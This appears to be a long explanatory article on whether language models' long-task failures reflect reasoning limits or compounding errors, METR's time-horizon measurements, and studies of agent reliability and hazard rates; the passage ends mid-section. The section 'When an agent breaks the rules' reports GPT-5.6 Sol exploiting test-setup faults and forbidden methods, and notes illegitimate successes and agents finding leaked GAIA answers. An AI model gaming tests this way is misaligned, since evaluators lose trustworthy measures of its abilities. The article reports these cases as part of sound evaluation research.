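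*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Long solutions come close to the limit on how much a model can write, and models sometimes cut a list of moves short, remarking that the pattern continues. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, had no solution at the larger sizes, yet the models still scored zero. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

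The objection about River Crossing was right. Apple's revised paper drops the impossible sizes but notes that most models already failed with three pairs of people, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The output limit is a weaker explanation. Lawsen estimates that it should not matter in Tower of Hanoi until about 12 or 13 disks, and he concedes that most models collapsed before nine. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but the method is so widely published that this is not evidence the model could have devised it.

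Sinha and colleagues blamed the failures on execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake. This would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since they already had it.

A steady rate of slips can look like a sudden collapse in this puzzle, because its length grows so quickly. Take an imaginary model that gets every move right with probability 99.73%, whatever the size of the puzzle:

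| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.4% |

A sharp drop is therefore poor evidence that reasoning has broken down. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report such drops across nine kinds of puzzle, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested. They interpret the drops as a sign of brittle pattern matching, but when discussing the Tower of Hanoi they note that compounding errors would also produce a sharp collapse.

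*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a better test, which kept the number of disks at ten and varied how many moves the model had to write. This made the task longer without changing the puzzle. The test also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed, and the shape of the decline matched what accumulating small random errors would produce.

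A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of Apple's results. At a rate that gives a model a 50% chance of a mistake by move 40, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Models seem to have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles, perhaps because they wrote out less of their reasoning. Length also doesn't easily explain the failures on River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, in which case the model may never have learned a plan to carry out.

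### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a language model completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason before answering. The model got around one move in a thousand wrong, so its chance of finishing alone would have been 0.999^1,048,575, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

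The researchers made each move a separate request. The model saw the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. Software threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. It repeated the request until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed the new position to the next request. No request included the history of earlier moves, so the model had no old mistakes in its context to imitate.

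If there is only one plausible wrong answer, and the software waits for a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing correctly is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where p is the chance that a single vote is right. With p = 99.9% and a lead of three, the error rate per move falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is then about 99.9%, whereas a lead of two would give only about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task would need only a few more votes per move.

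This reliability came from the whole system. The model supplied each move, but the software divided up the task, stored the position and counted the votes, and people supplied the strategy. The result is strong evidence that a model can be useful on long tasks despite execution errors, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could plan such a task.

Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some move, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that figure. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, typically because they miscounted a long row of identical pieces when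 writing out the new position. With one move per request and voting, GPT-5.2's success rate did not fall steadily as the puzzle grew, as it would if every move were equally prone to error. It solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces of each colour, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

Pushkin and Abbé got past these moves by changing what they asked the model when the votes disagreed. They had it predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then combined the predictions. GPT-5.2 then solved every 15-piece puzzle, but used more than five times as much text. Dividing a task into the smallest possible steps can therefore remove context that the model needs to get a difficult step right.

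Another solution is to let the model write and run a program. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models failed on long chains of logical steps without tools, but their accuracy per step stayed much steadier when they could run code. This works best when a program can do all the repetitive work, which is true of the Tower of Hanoi but not of most jobs.

On harder tasks, the surrounding software still makes a difference. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which a series of events must follow from one another. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness.

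## How long a task can current agents complete?

The best-known measure of what agents can do uses human working time, because software projects and research, unlike puzzles, don't divide into similar steps that can be counted. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates the time horizons of leading models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In early 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Both figures depend heavily on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted to the results.

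### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data, given only examples of the conversion, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30 takes eight hours. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks.

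METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. On the longer tasks, these people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR instead fixes the length at eight hours and uses people's average score in that time as the pass mark.

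According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent makes six separate attempts at each task, with limits on time and output length. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Partial progress on a hard task usually counts as failure, because the pass mark represents what a competent person achieves.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Written without the logarithm, the formula is

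success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four to eight, relative to where the agent starts on the curve. Kwa and colleagues had good grounds for this choice. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

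An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 would have a predicted success rate of about 25% on an eight-hour task, since t/h is 4, 4^0.8 is about 3.03, and the rate is 1/4.03. A constant hazard rate would give about 6%. The same agent's 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes, because success is 0.8 when (t/h)^0.8 equals 0.25, which makes t equal to 2 × 0.25^1.25 hours.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
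| --- | --- |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon is 23 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

The 80% horizon is 4^(1/β) times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the ratio between them depends only on β. The 80% horizon is four times shorter when β is 1 and about ten times shorter when β is 0.6. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how much work a user could safely hand over.

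### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one attempt code that a programmer would develop by trial and error.

A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks overall, but the chance of success varies from task to task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^k on these tasks would therefore start near 50% and fall towards a third, rather than zero, as k grew.

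The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A more typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

An agent's time horizon is weak evidence of what share of jobs AI could take over. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a newcomer to a project eight hours, and nearly all the tasks tested are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

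### The record from 2019 to 2026

The table gives horizons for selected models. The GPT-2 figure comes from emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper. The figures for GPT-4 to GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 release and may be slightly high, because they predate METR's correction of a statistical mistake that March. The figures for later models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

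| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour (0.5 to 1.8) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
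| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

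METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and runs thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks of this kind happened to be in the set, but they don't account for the possibility that the whole set is unlike real work.

The second column of results matters because it needn't rank models in the same order as the first. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon, though the intervals overlap too much for either difference to be reliable.

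METR described the Mythos Preview result as "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, so the upper part of the curve is based on very little data, and METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours from this task set is unreliable.

Growth in time horizons over the whole period is easier to establish than the horizon of any single model, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for models raises all of their horizons together. This changes the level of the trend more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. METR's more recent fit, for models released since 2023, gives 129 days (104 to 158). Part of the difference comes from the tasks. When METR switched to the larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although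 most of the models were the same.

On 20 November 2026, METR researchers published new results from much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update. A week is far longer than the 228 tasks could measure. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

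### How fast is progress at Anthropic?

These are all public models, and companies have stronger ones in-house. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range for this speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

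METR got this from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than from time horizons. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it called that share very uncertain. The most dramatic figure came from informal polls in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave it little weight because people answered the polls with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

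The estimate could be too high, since the index covers work that is easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Readers can't judge the estimate themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The acceleration is also much less obvious in public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the results from public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

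### When an agent breaks the rules

Measuring a time horizon means assuming that runs marked as successes really succeeded. In June 2026, METR found that this assumption was no longer safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness, sometimes by exploiting faults in the test setup and sometimes by using methods the task had forbidden. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

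| How METR treated rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these is a good estimate of what the model can do. Counting the runs as failures treats GPT-5.6 Sol as unable to do those tasks honestly, when it may not have tried. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous time. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR endorsed none of the three and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

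GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. According to Metavert, METR reported in May 2026 that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were found on review to be illegitimate. Rule-breaking also depends on how the harness and the task are worded, so the same model might have had a different measured time horizon with a different prompt.

### How much depends on the curve

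METR's formula assumes that success falls smoothly with the logarithm of task length. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both limits applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 8 hours, and its 80% horizon would rise from 70 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons would fall from ten to about three.

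Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption of a smooth fall. They estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve only a little to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also better predicts results held back from the fitting.

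GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so much of the apparent progress between them was across the range where difficulty barely rises with task length. That flat range doesn't explain the growth since then, which took place at lengths where difficulty rises steadily again.

Changing the fitted curve cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks. METR's January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. A small group of tasks can also change a result substantially. About 15% of the set is public. Leaving those tasks out makes little difference to most models, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40% because that model did so well on the public research tasks. METR has responded by building longer tasks and telling readers to expect errors of a factor of two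 in either direction.

### Whose working time?

A task that takes one person two hours can take another ten minutes. Kwa and colleagues compared completion times on five real problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code, because the staff already knew where to look. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would.

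A two-hour horizon, as METR measures it, could thus correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for the person who would otherwise have done the task. METR accepts this and says that its times suit a new hire or a freelancer. For an employer choosing between an agent and an experienced colleague, the 7-to-24-minute range is the relevant figure. Five problems are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

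Witkin complains more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. The original paper's sample had over 800 timed attempts in total, lasting 2,529 hours, but METR's own employees supplied the times for the shortest tasks. METR also used only the times from successful attempts. On the main group of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts. If those who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished, METR has underestimated both the length of the hard tasks and agents' time horizons. METR thinks the participants' lack of context matters more and that its times are probably too long.

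### Tidy tests and messy work

Witkin's main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own list of how they differ from real work supports him. A program must be able to score every answer, which rules out most questions of judgement. No other agents interfere, few tasks require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues examined how messiness affects agents' success. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was new or involved real-time coordination. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved just as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks of under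 an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups from the beginning of 2023.

METR holds that messiness lowers the time horizon but doesn't slow its growth. The first claim has held up well, since METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. The second is less certain because the original tasks covered only the tidy end of the messiness scale.

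METR's November 2026 update went further by including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There was some progress at designing tests, where METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

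OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original set. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's figures that the error is growing. He writes that OpenAI's horizon on internal work, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Slower growth is a more serious challenge to METR than a low horizon would be, because METR's reply to its critics depends on messy and tidy work improving at the same pace. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether they do, particularly as employees may give a model harder tasks once they trust it more.

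### Fields other than software

METR has also estimated horizons outside software, again by comparing agents' success with the time tasks take humans. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude is the difference between ten hours and six minutes. A horizon measured in programming therefore can't be used to estimate the horizon in another field, such as accountancy, even if both are doubling at the same rate.

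Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoided the problem of conversion by testing six models on real tasks from her workplace, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

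## How reliable are agents over a long task?

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how consistently an agent can complete the same task, or whether its performance gets worse as a task goes on. Running each task several times measures consistency fairly well. With some strong assumptions, it also provides partial evidence about whether performance gets worse during a task.

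### The same task, several times

Pass^4 is the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed. It is 50% for an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks, but only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, for an agent with a 50% chance on every task, although both have the same average success rate. The agents METR tested mostly either solved a task every time or failed it every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. It also cites Merlet Echavarría's estimate that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. That length would be about eight times shorter than the ordinary horizon if all tasks of the same length were equally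 hard for an agent (taking a β of 0.8, as in the earlier example).

GPT-4o's results on τ-bench follow the same pattern. Khanal and colleagues report that it solved 61% of the retail tasks when it had one attempt at each, and that its pass^8, the rate at which it solved a task in all eight of eight attempts, was 25%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

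### Reliability and accuracy

In the most detailed study of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
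| Robustness | How well the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

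The researchers tested agents on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent after it finished how confident it was.

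An early version of the study covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version covers 15 released over 24 months. In both, reliability had risen far less than accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent solved 28% of the tasks and another 50%, yet their reliability scores were 0.76 and 0.77. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

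The newest models on the tracker in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The finding therefore held up to about the middle of 2026, but the study has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the measures have problems. Four readers found a mistake in the original formula for outcome consistency, which gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed. Princeton replaced it with

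consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five now scores 0.36 on that task. Scores of 30% to 75% in the first announcement were really the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. With the new formula, scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Even the corrected formula has oddities. With only five runs, an agent with even odds on every task would score about 0.2 on average, because chance alone makes some sets of runs lopsided. And consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so the least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen.

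A more serious difficulty is that accuracy and reliability are on different scales. Twelve of the fifteen agents score above 0.9 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so that third has almost no room to rise. If agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than the raw scores suggest. The least accurate agent fails 83% of tasks and is 0.31 short of perfect reliability, while the most reliable agent fails 25% and is 0.13 short.

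The researchers also found that some agents could find the GAIA answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies, and they closed these loopholes for the final version. They acknowledge using only two sets of tasks and one harness for each. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add in *New Paper*, an essay about the study, that agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

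### The half-life model

A reliable agent should also be as dependable in the fifth hour of a task as in the first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents are roughly like this. In his model, the chance of failing is the same in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon h is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

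success = 0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then tested, it was about a quarter (15 minutes compared with 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

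The model fitted METR's original results about as well as METR's own curve, and it has one adjustable number instead of two. But the two curves predict very different success rates for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. The table compares them for an agent with a two-hour horizon, again using a β of 0.8 for METR's curve.

| | Half-life model | METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 21 minutes |
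| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 6% | 25% |

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing their errors, or the difference may come from combining results from people of different ability.

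In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. He wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all, and that it falls during a task. The evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve,

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the timescale and κ sets the direction of the hazard rate. When κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. Below 1 the hazard rate falls, and above 1 it rises. Zhao reports that such fits have given a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. More recent METR results seem to agree. For every model in the earlier table of time horizons that has an 80% horizon, it is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, although failures on very easy tasks may exaggerate the gap.

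If the hazard rate really fell during a task, an agent that had worked for a few hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just started, so there would be little reason to interrupt it and start again.

### What a time horizon curve leaves open

Zhao argues that no curve of this kind can show that the hazard rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

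Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. The last column of the table shows the hazard rate that someone would infer from the average success rates alone.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
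| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The apparent hazard rate falls by almost two thirds, even though the agent is no less likely to fail late in a task than at the start. At eight hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so making the tasks an hour longer lowers the average success rate only a little further.

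A hazard rate that rises within every task can also produce an average curve of this shape if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Zhao proves this for METR's formula. Here k is the Weibull number for a single task, while κ is the one fitted to the average across tasks. A curve with slope β is compatible with any k equal to or greater than β. If β is 0.8, k could be 0.8 (a falling hazard rate), 1 (constant) or 2 (rising), and even perfect measurements of the curve couldn't distinguish them. The hazard rate would have to be rising if β were above 1, but no other value of β would determine the direction. With β above 1, the 80% horizon would be more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

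### How repeated runs help

Running the same task twice provides the missing information. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability 0.9², or 81%, if the task is easy and 0.5², or 25%, if it is hard. The average is 53%, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task.

This match doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. When the hazard rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single run reaches that total in less than two hours. If the rate falls, a single run takes longer to reach it.

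A researcher can therefore measure pass^2 for tasks of one length, then find the length at which a single run has the same success rate. In Zhao's model, the second length is 2^(1/k) times the first. A ratio of 2 means a constant hazard rate, a lower ratio means a rising one, and a higher ratio means a falling one. If an agent solved each task either every time or never, pass^2 would equal the ordinary success rate and the ratio would be 1. Close agreement between runs, like that in METR's data, therefore suggests a rising hazard rate.

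The table gives the ratios, calculated from Zhao's estimates, for the five leading models on METR's original 170 tasks. The ratios use only pairs of runs that METR started at different times.

| Model | Ratio of lengths (2 if the hazard rate is constant) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15–1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13–1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09–1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12–1.73 |
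| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02–1.52 |

Every interval is below 2, which suggests that these agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, contrary to Ord's revised view. The result is less certain for the January 2026 set of 228 tasks. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten leading models had intervals entirely below 2. When he used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none did. No model's interval was entirely above 2 in his main analyses of either set, so he found no evidence of a falling hazard rate, though he couldn't rule one out.

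Zhao's method needs several assumptions that the data can't confirm. It assumes that only the difficulty of the task makes runs agree with one another. If a server fault spoils every run METR launches on the same afternoon, the runs agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard rate will wrongly seem to rise. Comparing runs from different days helps, but not if the same fault persists. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR didn't repeat hard tasks more often at some lengths than at others. Finally, it assumes that METR's formula describes the average curve correctly.

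Most importantly, the method assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that carries on for another hour. METR's data can't be used to test this because each task has only one length. Tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for agents from the first minute, with the agents getting no worse as they work. Zhao points out that METR's results fit this explanation equally well.

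### Studies that vary the length

In March 2026, Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of different lengths in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the standard harness, the average success rate was 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of up to half an hour, 51% on tasks of up to two hours and 52% on longer ones.

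Their figures mostly suggest that success falls more slowly than a constant rate of failure would predict, although they concluded the opposite. They treat a task in the half-hour to two-hour group as four times as long as a short one, so with a constant rate of failure, a model's success rate on these tasks would be its rate on short tasks raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 85% of these tasks, compared with a predicted 74%. The gap would be wider if length were measured in human time, since these tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones.

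However, each group contains different tasks, so the results can't show what happens within a single task. The kind of work mattered more than its length. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document processing job that takes a person an hour may need only four to eight actions from an agent. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. Failures this early can't result from a decline over a long run, which supports the idea that long tasks are harder from the outset.

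Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts acting incoherently. By their count, DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, while most of the weaker models almost never did. But their threshold amounts to using at least four different tools in five consecutive actions, which an agent might well do when working normally. It would also miss an agent stuck repeating one action.

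*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) came closer to varying only length by using artificial tasks with a set number of steps. It tested nine models, most of them small or already old when the study appeared in September 2026. In one task, the agent must follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. The last column of the table gives the result expected at 16 steps, calculated from the eight-step result by assuming a constant hazard rate.

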